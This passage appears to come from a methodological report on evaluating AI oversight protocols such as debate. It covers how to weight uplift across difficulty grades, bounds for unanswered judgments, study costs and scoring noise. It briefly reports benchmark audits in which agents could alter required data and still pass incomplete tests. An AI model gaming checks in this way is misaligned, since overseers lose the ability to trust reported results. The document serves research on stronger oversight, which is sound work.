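| No determinate answer | 20% | Report verdicts withheld | Report verdicts withheld | Report verdicts withheld | Undefined | Undefined |

In this example, the protocol produces the most uplift in grade 1, but people there would have done slightly better by copying the model. The protocol improves on the model most in grade 3, where the model is weakest. Random error could easily produce gaps of a point or two, so the table should also give standard errors.

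The laboratory should weight the three uplifts by how common each grade is, rather than report their simple average of 10 points, and give bounds for the judgments without answers. The 200 judgments that have answers fall into grades 1 to 3, which make up 10%, 20% and 20% of all judgments and contribute 1.4 + 2 + 1.2 = 4.6 points. If the laboratory assumes that the protocol does no harm on the other half and helps no more than it does in grade 3, that half adds between 0 and 3 points, so the true uplift is between 4.6 and 7.6 points before allowing for random error. Without those assumptions, it could be from −45.4 to 54.6. The report should state the assumptions next to the range so that readers can reject them.

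Some evaluators already report unscored tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which tests agents that build their own software tools, bases its main score only on tasks with a definite check. It reports the others separately and never gives an answer credit just for being long or looking plausible.

A score can also cover less of a single task than it seems to. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose keeping separate records of what the work must produce and what the score checks. In one task, an agent had to upload the rows of a user list. The tests checked that the program ran and wrote a non-empty file, but never compared the rows with the list. In 13 of the 25 tasks Hua and colleagues audited, an agent could alter the data and still pass.

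One suggested rule for requirements that a test doesn't check depends on where the requirement comes from. If the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims include it, researchers should add a check or narrow their claim. If it comes only from the wider job, the score can stand, but researchers should state the limits of their claim. An oversight study could follow the same rule. Suppose its protocol is meant to help people judge whether a paper supports its main claim, but the test asks only about facts in the paper. The researchers should then add interpretive questions or claim only that the protocol helps people find facts.

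### What the better design costs

The largest cost comes from the number of items. If both arms answer the same questions, the three-grade study needs about 3,090 of them. At about $830 per question, which is what Sehwag and colleagues spent, the questions would cost about $2.6 million. The 6,180 judgments would also take people 2,060 hours at 20 minutes each.

AI judges are far cheaper than human judges, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models, about 150 times as many as from people. But the two kinds of judge responded differently to debate, so a precise estimate for AI judges may be a poor guide to how people respond.

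Scores also get noisier as questions become harder to settle, and the noise can look like a real fall in uplift. Suppose the specialists who score grade 3 randomly mark 10% of verdicts wrongly on questions with two options. A true uplift of 14 points would then be measured as 11.2, because the errors pull both groups' scores towards 50%. Researchers can estimate the noise by having two specialists score some items independently. METR used fixes that projects had already accepted for a similar purpose. Double scoring adds to the cost of grade 3, which is already the most expensive.

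Development would slow down too. A team comparing 20 versions of a protocol at this sample size would need about 65,000 judgments, even if all the versions shared one unaided group. Teams are unlikely to pay for that every time they change a prompt. They could instead screen versions on cheap grade 1 tasks and run the full study on two or three finalists. This favours versions that work best on questions with clear answers, so at least one finalist should be chosen for another reason, such as doing well on a small set of interpretive questions or encouraging people to withhold verdicts.

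Several of the other measures are easy to adopt. Logging the target judgments takes some staff time, and scoring the model alone takes little work once the answer key exists. Breaking results down by dataset, as Gorbett and Jana did, requires no new data. A small laboratory could do all of this with 150 items per arm, as long as it also reported that its study was too small to show whether uplift falls.
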